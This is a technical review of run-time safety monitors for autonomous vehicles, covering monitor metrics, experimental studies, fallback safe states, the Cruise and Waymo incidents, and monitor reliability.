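Suppose a monitor for the invented car goes through a test of 1,000 situations, 50 of them hazardous.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 855 | 20 |

Dario and colleagues use three measures, each of which divides one of these counts by the total number of situations:

- safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, here 30 / 1,000 = 0.030;
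- residual hazard is the hazard that it leaves, here 20 / 1,000 = 0.020;
- availability cost is the safe operation lost to false alarms, here 95 / 1,000 = 0.095.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor, which is 0.050 here. A monitor that flagged everything would leave no residual hazard, but its availability cost would be 0.95. A monitor that flagged 125 situations at random, as many as the monitor in the table, would have an average safety gain of about 0.006.

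The monitor in the table flags 60 per cent of the hazardous situations and 10 per cent of the safe ones. If its alarms were unrelated to danger, the two shares would be the same. A situation it flags is therefore more likely to be hazardous than one it doesn't flag.

These formulas count all hazards equally and treat a situation as safe once it is flagged. Salvi and colleagues apply the general form of the measures, in which engineers give each outcome a score, so a fatal crash could count for more than a dented bumper.

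### Novelty and error in image classifiers

In 2022, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which still missed some of a classifier's errors in tests with unfamiliar objects. It missed a larger share of the errors in tests with two other kinds of unfamiliar picture: ordinary pictures with altered brightness, sharpness or resolution, and pictures with tiny changes designed to mislead the network. In those tests it also rejected many pictures that the classifier got right. A perfect score for novelty can therefore give a false impression of safety.

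The team also compared six real monitors in 54 tests and found that ranking them by how well they detected novelty gave a different order from ranking them by how well they detected errors. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting novelty, so a developer who chose by novelty scores could have passed over it. For monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers used the best possible value, which they could find only because they had the correct answers.

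*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) examines how much a monitor's performance depends on having examples of the threat when its threshold is tuned. It comes from the same group and uses the same image datasets as the earlier work, so it is not independent confirmation. The researchers paired 24 monitors with nine threats, such as blur or unfamiliar objects. They tuned each threshold in four ways, using ordinary images alone or ordinary images plus examples of the threat being tested, the eight other threats, or all nine.

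Thresholds worked best when tuned on the threat the monitor would later face. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not help, and with those included, examples of the coming threat made no measurable difference. For developers who do not know which threat to expect, the researchers recommend tuning on ordinary pictures alone and choosing the threshold with the highest g-mean. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct answers left unflagged. It is √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73 in the invented test and zero for a monitor that flags everything.

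The common F1 score lacks this protection. If 80 per cent of the tuning pictures are errors, a monitor that rejects everything gets an F1 score of 0.89. When the researchers first tuned the threshold by F1, the monitor rejected every test picture in 116 of 864 experiments.

Engineers who know about the shining tar seams can tune the invented car's monitor threshold on examples of them. They cannot do this for a carnival float that nobody anticipated. A test that tunes and evaluates a monitor on the same kind of threat therefore overstates how well the monitor will handle the float.

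### Errors and hazards in street pictures

Salvi and colleagues compared their fuzzy-rule monitor with three other learned monitors and a random one, using real street pictures held out from training. A picture contains an error if the object detector misses an object. The error is hazardous if a missed object is a car in the marked region ahead. The shares below are calculated from the published safety gains, residual hazards and availability costs.

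| Monitor | Pictures with an error flagged | Pictures without an error flagged | Hazardous pictures flagged | Other pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 39% | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 40% | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The decision tree has some ability to detect errors, but none of the monitors convincingly detects hazards. The neural network flagged most of the hazardous pictures because it flagged most pictures of any kind. The published rates imply that only about a dozen of the roughly 1,100 pictures with errors, or just over 1%, were hazardous by the researchers' definition. That is too few to rank the monitors, but it shows how rarely the errors were hazardous.

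Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that their monitor increased safety more than the others. Their results support only the narrower claim that it raised few false alarms. They attribute the low safety gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little hazard to remove. But the detector still missed something in about 40 per cent of the pictures.

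The figures are also inconsistent. If all the monitors were tested on the same pictures, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for each monitor, but for errors the total ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. Dividing the same counts by two different numbers of pictures would explain the differences among the learned monitors without affecting the shares in the table. It would not explain the random monitor's figures, because that monitor should have flagged equal shares of pictures with and without errors.

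### Three monitors in series

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from the training data. They counted an answer as wrong if the software missed the runway, drew a box in the wrong place, or drew a box that overlapped the true one too little. They required the overlap to be at least 70 per cent of the total area covered by the two boxes, which is a strict threshold. The software was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images by this standard.

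Each image passed through up to three monitors. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the operational design domain (ODD). The second, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, compared four image properties, including brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training images. The third was a box monitor on the software's internal features. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

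| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
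| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors in series, the ODD monitor rejected about 102 images that the software had got wrong, the OOD monitor another 62 and the box monitor another 51. Together they caught 48 per cent of the errors. They also rejected about 352, 257 and 80 images, respectively, that the software had got right.

On its own, the OOD monitor flagged 20 per cent of the wrong images and 19 per cent of the correct ones. Four fifths of its alarms were for images the software handled correctly. Novelty, at least as measured by these four properties, was almost unrelated to error. The box monitor did better, flagging 20 per cent of the wrong images and 8 per cent of the correct ones.

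Together, the three monitors caught 48 per cent of errors. They would have caught 51 per cent if they had caught errors independently, so they overlap only slightly more than chance would produce. Combining them cut residual hazard by almost half, but largely because they rejected 41 per cent of all images. The images they accepted were hardly more trustworthy than before, and adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not improve this.

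Dario and colleagues kept the OOD monitor simple to illustrate the principle, so a better one might give different results. The ODD monitor's false alarms are a special case, because the system is not meant to operate in those positions even if it finds the runway. The researchers conclude that the resulting availability is too low for safety-critical use.

### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. They left out the ODD monitor because these changes do not affect the aircraft's recorded position. The table shows four of the 15 combinations.

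| Corruption | Software wrong | OOD monitor flags wrong / correct images | Box monitor flags wrong / correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
| Noise, strong | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor left no measurable residual hazard under several corruptions, but in six of the 15 it did so by rejecting at least 99.8 per cent of the images. In medium fog, it rejected 79 per cent of the images that the software got right. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the software's error rate, yet the monitor raised about as many alarms as on the original images. The monitor responds to changes in the four properties, and frosted blur changes them very little.

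The box monitor performed worst under strong noise, where it flagged correct images far more often than wrong ones. This is probably because it examines the features of each box that the software draws. If noise prevents the software from finding a runway, there may be no box to examine.

Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for such corruptions because they are rare in practice. That argument is weaker for a road vehicle in a region where fog is common.

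Corrupted images can also be used to train monitors. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that applies every combination of, for example, five levels of haze and five of blur to a set of road-sign pictures. Engineers measure the sign classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 sets and label the whole set based on that accuracy. Accuracy above 90 per cent could mean normal operation, for example, and accuracy below 20 per cent an emergency stop. A monitor then learns to predict the label from the picture.

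This ties the alarm to measured performance, with limits taken from a safety analysis. The label still describes a condition rather than an individual answer, so if the classifier gets 85 of the 100 pictures in a set right, all 100 carry the same label.

The corruptions are also simpler than real weather. Vardal and colleagues simulate haze by blending each pixel *x* with a haze colour *C*:

*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*,

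where *ε* is the strength. In their example, *ε* is the same across the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A car in fog may therefore see the kerb clearly and miss the lorry 80 m ahead, and success on uniformly hazy pictures is weak evidence about that situation.

### End-to-end driving models

Advani and colleagues tested monitors on VAD, a model that turns camera images directly into a planned path, using recorded city drives. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's path over the next three seconds, or if it would have hit someone the human driver avoided. Of 5,119 test frames, 1,606 were failures.

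The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other frame. A score unrelated to failure has an AUROC of 0.5. The novelty of the front camera's features had an AUROC of 0.500, and the novelty of the model's bird's-eye view of the scene had an AUROC of 0.526. A monitor trained on labelled failures reached 0.900 using only the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path. Adding the model's internal planning features did not improve that result.

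Novelty monitors scored higher with LaneSegNet, a model that maps the lanes around the car, with scores from 0.636 to 0.729. Results for one model therefore do not reliably predict results for another, even when novelty is measured the same way. The best novelty monitor flagged 16 per cent of the frames, and the average lane error was 0.66 m in those frames and 0.47 m in the others. A monitor trained on labelled errors scored 0.825 using only the predicted lanes.

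The high score for VAD should also be interpreted cautiously, because a plan that differs from the human driver's is not necessarily dangerous. After three seconds, 79 per cent of the planned paths were more than 1 m ahead of or behind the human driver, often only because the planned speed was different. When Advani and colleagues counted only plans that passed within 1 m of another road user, the best monitor's score fell to 0.705. For plans that newly touched the edge of the road, it was 0.818.

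Pooling different kinds of driving can also inflate a monitor's score. When detecting plans that pointed in the wrong direction, several monitors scored above 0.9 overall but close to chance within sharp bends. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well overall by recognising turns.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor to predict whether a plan would bring the car within 1 m of another road user. The monitor uses the driving model's internal features and compares the planned path with the predicted paths of all nearby road users. On recorded drives, it scored 0.90 to 0.91 for four driving models, including VAD and UniAD. A general measure of uncertainty scored 0.64 for UniAD.

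This is much better than Advani and colleagues' 0.705, although both teams used VAD, the same collection of drives and a margin of 1 m. The predicted paths of other road users explain part of the gap, but a version of the new monitor without them still scored 0.85 for VAD. The teams also trained their monitors and measured the margin differently, which may account for the rest.

Even the better monitor would interrupt the car often. At a threshold that detected half of the close approaches, 47 to 63 per cent of its alarms were correct, depending on the driving model. That share fell to about 37 to 43 per cent at a threshold that detected 70 per cent of the close approaches.

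### Alarms and crashes in closed-loop simulation

In tests on recorded drives, the car does not act on the model's plan, so a small error cannot grow into a large one and an alarm cannot prevent a crash. In closed-loop simulation, the car follows the model's plan and the simulator generates what the car encounters next.

The earliest closed-loop results support novelty as a sign of danger. Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle, an autoencoder monitor, on a set of 765 labelled crashes and departures from the road, and it anticipated most of them at its looser threshold. But the researchers provoked these failures by adding darkness, rain or snow, which also made the images unusual, so the test design made novelty and danger coincide. When Yu and colleagues ran SelfOracle on images from Alpamayo 1.5 without choosing scenes this way, it missed most of the unsafe paths.

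*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) adds failures of another kind, produced by altering the driving network itself. The camera images can then look ordinary until the car goes wrong, which puts a monitor of images at a disadvantage. Monitors based on the network's uncertainty outperformed SelfOracle, and the best reached an F3 score of 94 per cent. F3 gives much more weight to misses than to false alarms:

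F3 = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of alarms that are right and *R* the share of failures caught. If a monitor caught every failure, it could reach 94 per cent with 39 per cent of its alarms false.

Xiong and colleagues tested a monitor that brakes the car to a standstill when it estimates that the risk is high. Their simulator builds dangerous scenes from real recordings, with a vehicle standing in the way or approaching from the front or side. The braking reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that alarms can prevent crashes, because the experiment counted collisions after the car had responded and did not assume that every flagged situation becomes safe.

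The result supports monitors that learn from labelled collisions but does not test a learned nominal model. The scenes are also far more dangerous than normal traffic. Half of the samples in this simulation led to a collision, and at a threshold that detected half of those collisions, 95 per cent of the alarms were correct. If only one sample in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 2 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A lower collision rate also does not show whether the monitor causes needless stops, because a car that braked all the time would probably have fewer collisions in such scenes too.

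A broader test needs many routes with and without incidents. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares alerts with collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route, using three driving models on 220 simulated routes. An event counts as anticipated if at least one alert occurs within a set time before it. The alert threshold is set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless frames.

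Under that rule, a monitor can get credit for alarms that precede an event only by chance. If the set time is two seconds, or 40 frames, and false alarms are independent from frame to frame, at least one would fall within that time in 87 per cent of cases, even if the monitor's alarms were unrelated to danger. If false alarms came in runs of 20 frames, the figure would be about 14 per cent. The share of events anticipated is therefore meaningful only when compared with the share of equally long, uneventful stretches in which the monitor raised an alert.

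### From the tests to the road

How closely novelty matches danger depends largely on how researchers produce the failures. A novelty monitor appears to work well when they make a car fail by adding snow, but it may do no better than chance when failures arise in ordinary scenes, as with VAD. Both kinds of failure occur on real roads, but none of these studies measured their proportions, so we cannot use the experiments to estimate a miss rate for the invented car. The results are still evidence against judging danger by novelty alone.

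The experiments also suggest which monitors to combine. On the runway images, combinations that included the box monitor made the accepted answers somewhat more reliable, while the OOD monitor mainly reduced the number of answers accepted. With the driving models, adding information about the planned path and nearby road users helped more than adding further information from the model's internal features. Pairing a novelty monitor with one trained on dangerous outcomes is therefore reasonable, provided that testers report false alarms for the pair rather than for each monitor separately.

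The runway results carry over to cars least well. Each image in the main test contained exactly one runway, and the first monitor could rely on the aircraft's measured position. A street contains an unknown number of people and vehicles, and no sensor measures how many the software should have found. An aircraft can also tolerate some false alarms because it can usually climb away and try again if it rejects its runway detection early enough, whereas a car that rejects its camera data at 50 km/h is still moving through traffic.

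## Whether the car has a safe state to go to

A driverless car that abandons a trip has to stop somewhere on or beside a road, and no stopping place is safe in every situation. Even a correct warning from the monitor therefore helps only if the car can do something safer than driving on.

If a driver-assistance function fails, it can switch off and leave the driver to take over. But if the whole driving function of a driverless car shuts down at 50 km/h on a level road, the car rolls on with nobody steering or braking. If it slows by 0.2 m/s every second, it travels almost 500 m before it stops. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a system must be fail-operational (able to keep working despite a failure) whenever deactivating it does not immediately lead to a safe state.

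### A vehicle for which stopping was enough

One project needed only a single safe state. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes an unmanned vehicle that shields roadworks on German motorways. It drives along the hard shoulder 80 to 100 m behind a leading vehicle, at no more than 10 km/h. Its safe state is "safe halt", which means slowing to a standstill and staying there. The developers could use this response in every scenario because the vehicle was slow and operated in a limited area. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier (0.5 seconds and 6 m/s²), it stops within about 2 m, compared with 23 m for a car at 50 km/h. It is also already on the hard shoulder, whereas other vehicles would first have to get there.

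The narrow task also lowered the safety rating needed for steering. If the vehicle swerved into moving traffic at full lock, other drivers could hardly avoid it, so the engineers rated this event ASIL D. They then limited the steering angle to 3 degrees, which is enough for motorway bends. The vehicle would then enter the traffic more slowly, so the rating fell to ASIL B. This limit would not work for a car driving in town, which has to turn at junctions.

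Even so, stopping on the shoulder carries risk. Lorries crashing into protective vehicles are a major cause of death among German road workers, which is why the project wanted a vehicle with nobody in it. A lorry can still hit the halted vehicle, but it will not kill a worker inside. Passengers in a robotaxi stopped on the same shoulder would be at risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that engineers find it much harder to settle on safe states once a vehicle has more varied tasks.

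### How the safe state depends on the situation

Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, defines a safe state as any state whose risk is below a budget, and has engineers work out what that means for each driving situation. The analysis grows quickly. For one general situation, automated driving with an occasional handover to a human, he combined ten causal factors, such as a sensor fault or low fuel, and obtained 7,128 possible risk states. He reduced these to 112 by considering only the ways the car directly enters a dangerous state.

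A small difference in where the car stops can determine whether another vehicle hits it. Suppose the car stops in its lane 30 m beyond a blind bend, and a human driver comes round the bend at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that driver needs 37 m to stop and hits the car at about 33 km/h. If the car had rolled on another 20 m, the driver would have stopped in time.

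Speed and distance also determine whether the car can still reach a safe state. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. It recommends that engineers define the boundary between a safe state, in which the car still meets its safety goal, and a risk-minimal state, in which it can only reduce the harm. For the invented car at 50 km/h, the boundary is 23 m before the crossing. If the monitor raises its alarm 15 m before the crossing, the car reaches it at 35 km/h even with immediate braking. On a slippery road that limits deceleration to 3 m/s², the boundary is 39 m before the crossing.

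Kröger and Brettin compare stopping places by road type. Engineers do not usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe, because the surrounding traffic is so much faster. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. On urban and rural roads, the difference in speed is smaller and other drivers are more used to stopped vehicles. The comparison is qualitative, and they say real figures could change the ranking.

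They also conclude that if a fallback in some area would end in an unacceptable position, the area should perhaps be excluded from the car's operational design domain (ODD), even if the driving function can handle the road. For example, a manufacturer could exclude a long tunnel without lay-bys. The car would then enter a road only if a safe state were available there.

### What each response needs and what it risks

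A car that receives an "unsafe" verdict has options other than stopping. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to match the different ways a system can degrade. The table ranks five responses by the risk each would add on a motorway, lowest first. The ranking is rough and assumes that the necessary equipment works.

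| Response | What must keep working | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with more caution | the whole driving function | little, but most of the original hazard remains |
| Reduce speed | perception, steering and brakes | faster traffic closes in from behind |
| Leave the lane and stop | lane detection, a view to the side and rear, steering and brakes | a collision while moving across, then some risk at the roadside |
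| Stop in the lane | brakes, and steering in a bend | a rear-end collision, blocked traffic |
| Hand over to a person | a radio link or an alert occupant, plus one of the other responses in the meantime | delay and human error, on top of the risk of waiting |

The responses that add the least risk tend to need the most equipment, but a learned monitor's alarm may be a reason to doubt that same equipment. If the monitor flags the camera images as unfamiliar, the car cannot simply trust those images to find the hard shoulder.

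*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) describes two ways to bring a car to a safe state after a failure. The normal driving function may still be able to carry out the manoeuvre. If it can't maintain a safe state, a separate function called Safe Halt takes over and brings the car to a condition selected in advance. Both designs need a component that chooses which path the car follows and keeps working through the failure.

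In *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver*, Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues (2024) describe a planner that regularly works out an emergency stop for the current surroundings while the car is still working properly. The planner sets a hydraulic and mechanical system to perform that stop. After a failure, the system carries it out "blindly", without depending on any particular electronic component. The plan can be only as good as the last prediction before the failure. A stop from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds, and a cyclist can enter the path in that time.

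*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) allows a detour or a comfortable stop while enough of the system works. Its lowest mode is an emergency stop, in which the controller commands the brakes to stop the car as quickly as possible, without sensing its surroundings. The concept assumes that the car is then immediately in a safe state. A proof that the car always reaches this mode therefore does not show that the car is safe there, and on a motorway that is harder to ensure than reaching the mode.

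A great deal has to go right when a car hands over to a person, even though this looks like the most cautious response. According to Kröger and Brettin, a remote operator must understand the situation inside and outside the car after a stop, establish whether the cause has gone, and decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or limp to a better place. Most of the operator's information comes from the car's own sensors, which may be the reason for the stop. Moving a stranded car adds further risks, because the connection may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options.

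### When stopping does less harm than driving on

Availability cost, the share of safe operation lost to false alarms, does not count the injuries that a needless stop can cause. To include them, let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right and *L* the expected harm if the hazard is real and the car drives on. A response adds harm *S* of its own, whether or not the hazard is real, and leaves a share *q* of *L* in place, because braking may come too late. The expected harm is

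- *pL* if the car drives on;
- *S* + *pqL* if it responds.

Responding is better if

*p* > *S* / [(1 − *q*)*L*].

The following numbers are invented. Harm is the probability of a serious injury. A hazard that the car ignores on a motorway causes such an injury one time in five, so *L* = 0.2.

| Response | Added harm *S* | Share of harm left *q* | Better than driving on if the alarm is right more than |
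|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed | 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 1 time in 8,000 |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Stop in the lane | 1 in 500 | 25% | 1 time in 75 |

A needless stop in the lane does a hundredth of the harm of a missed hazard, so stopping there does more harm than good when false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than a hundred to one. They often outnumber them by far more. For the invented detector, whose alarms were right about once in 1,000 times, slowing down reduces expected harm by about a third compared with driving on. Stopping on the shoulder leaves it roughly unchanged, and stopping in the lane multiplies it by about ten.

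A response has to be better than the other available responses as well as better than driving on. If the car can slow down, pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane, slowing down is the best of the three when fewer than about one in 220 alarms are right. Pulling onto the shoulder is best between about one in 220 and one in 26, and stopping in the lane is best above that. If there is no shoulder, stopping in the lane is better than slowing down once about one in 35 alarms are right.

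These limits depend on how long the car stands still. Suppose the 1 in 500 figure comes from ten minutes in the lane at a risk of 1 in 5,000 per minute. The 1.3 per cent limit for a lane stop then falls to 0.13 per cent if someone gets the car moving after one minute, and rises to 8 per cent if the car stands there for an hour. Kröger and Brettin cite Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues for the similar point that whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable depends on how often cars enter it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it.

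The calculation needs *p*, but a learned nominal model gives only a score. Engineers would have to estimate from experience how often alarms with a given score are right, separately for motorways and town streets. They can also reduce the need for a hard choice by adapting the driving beforehand. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limits on the car's planned path to the situation, using acceptance criteria for several levels of injury. Its simulated case includes a jaywalking pedestrian ahead and a vehicle behind that could hit the car, so braking harder isn't automatically counted as safer.

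### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software would have the car pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

Koopman and Widen discuss an incident on 2 October 2023 in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the robotaxi's software then selected the wrong response. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

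| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead. Braking at this moment would have avoided contact. |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over. |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body resists the motion. |
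| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving. |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows down. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging the pedestrian about 6 m. |

The fallback logic treated a position out of traffic as safer than the traffic lane. That would often be right after a scrape along the side of another car, but the logic did not account for the person under the car. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

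The dragging ended because a check on the car's own motion detected that it was not moving as it should, and the system slowed the car down without identifying the cause. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 m. This supports the view that a deviation can be a useful warning even when nobody has listed its cause, although the response came four seconds after the dragging began.

The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure. The case therefore fits ISO 21448's functional insufficiencies rather than ISO 26262's safe state, which presupposes a failure. Koopman again says the car should locate the person before it moves, and he thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified. He speculates that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis might have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. He also warns readers to assume that the reports present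 Cruise as favourably as possible.

Cruise recalled 950 units of the software. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles (16 to 160 million km), which is rare enough for a test fleet to miss. With the updated software, the car would have stayed stationary.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two years later, cars caused problems by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that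 the requests backed up, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

The remote staff could not drive the cars away. An operator advises the car on the safest action but does not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025) reports in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

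*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis rather than stoppages. Both figures probably come from the same data, and since one car can stop several times, the number of cars may be much lower. SFCTA also counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

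The fallback logic treated waiting for confirmation as safe. That is reasonable for a single car at a single broken signal, and Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages. The logic did not account for one event making a large part of the fleet request confirmation at the same time. In a hypothetical case, ten operators who each need 20 seconds per request can answer 30 requests a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits ten minutes. At five requests a minute, there would normally be hardly any wait.

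Learned monitors could cause the same kind of surge. If every car in a fleet uses the same nominal model and the training data contain few examples of unlit traffic lights, a power cut may trigger alarms in all the cars at once. A fallback that depends on people needs enough of them to handle those simultaneous alarms, but tests of single cars measure only the ordinary response delay.

Waymo's remedy was to tell its cars about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively and request help less often. Cruise, by contrast, made its cars stay put more often. Both changes are plausible because the situations differed. A car that has hit a person should wait for someone to check the scene, while a car at a dark junction with an ambulance behind it should usually clear the way.

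A smaller breakdown followed on 4 July 2026. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars. Some stood long enough to drain their batteries, and tow trucks had to remove several. Nobody was injured, though one car caught fire after driving over fireworks. KQED, a local broadcaster, reports that a city supervisor submitted a letter of inquiry. Waymo has not published an account of what its software classified as safe, so this case cannot be analysed like the other two. It does show that a car's condition can worsen after it stops, since a car with a flat battery cannot make way for a fire engine even if an operator tells it to.

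### Unsafe stops and the reporting rules

SAE reads the draft UN rules as requiring no report when a car reaches its mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place. In its comment of 26 April 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE applies the same reading to conflicts that occur while the car is reaching that condition. The summary does not indicate that SAE wanted either kind of event to be reported.

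On that reading, the reporting item on failures to reach the condition would leave out much of what went wrong in San Francisco. A car stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on may count as having reached its mitigated risk condition, even if it blocks an ambulance for an hour. The item may not cover the Cruise car either, because that car also completed a stop, although a collision with a pedestrian would presumably have to be reported under another item.

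It is unclear whether the text adopted in June 2026 changed this. The summary of UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists behaviour in failure situations and safety monitoring after deployment among the document's subjects, but does not mention unsafe stopping places. The drafters planned to refine the guidance for a session in September 2026, and it is not due to be considered for adoption until March 2027, so they still have time to address the point.

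The omission would affect more than enforcement, because whether a car should stop in its lane depends heavily on how much harm such stops cause. The calculation above used an invented figure of 1 in 500 for that harm. Manufacturers could replace it with a measured one if they recorded where each car stopped, for how long, and what happened around it.

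## How a learned monitor can itself be shown to be reliable

Even a car with a good place to stop goes there only if its monitor notices that something is wrong. A dangerous failure reaches the road when the driving function fails and the monitor misses the failure. The rate at which this happens is

*λ*<sub>missed</sub> = *λ*<sub>F</sub> × *P*(miss | failure),

where *λ*<sub>F</sub> is the number of hazardous failures of the driving function per hour and *P*(miss | failure) is the share of those failures that the monitor misses. If the driving function fails 10<sup>−4</sup> times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses 10 per cent of the failures, 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour get through.

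The miss rate in this formula can differ greatly from the miss rate for hazardous situations in general. Suppose engineers put the invented car through 1,000 hazardous situations, with these results:

| | Driving function copes | Driving function fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| No alarm | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The monitor misses 10 per cent of all the situations but 60 per cent of the failures. With the same 10<sup>−4</sup> failures an hour, 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour go undetected, six times as many as the overall miss rate would give. The other 70 misses cause no harm because the driving function handled those situations without help.

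A monitor's miss rate can be much higher when the driving function fails than it is overall, if the same conditions make both components more likely to fail. Suppose 1 per cent of hazardous situations occur in low sun, where the driving function fails half the time and the monitor misses 90 per cent. In all other conditions, the driving function fails one time in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5 per cent. Even if the two components fail independently within each condition, the monitor misses 76 per cent of the driving function's failures, compared with less than 6 per cent of all hazardous situations.

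### A component that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a way around estimating this overlap. They consider a complex channel A beside a channel B that is simple enough to contain no faults at all. B counts as perfect if it would never fail in its whole operating life. If A fails on a given demand with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and B is imperfect with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, then

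*P*(both fail) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

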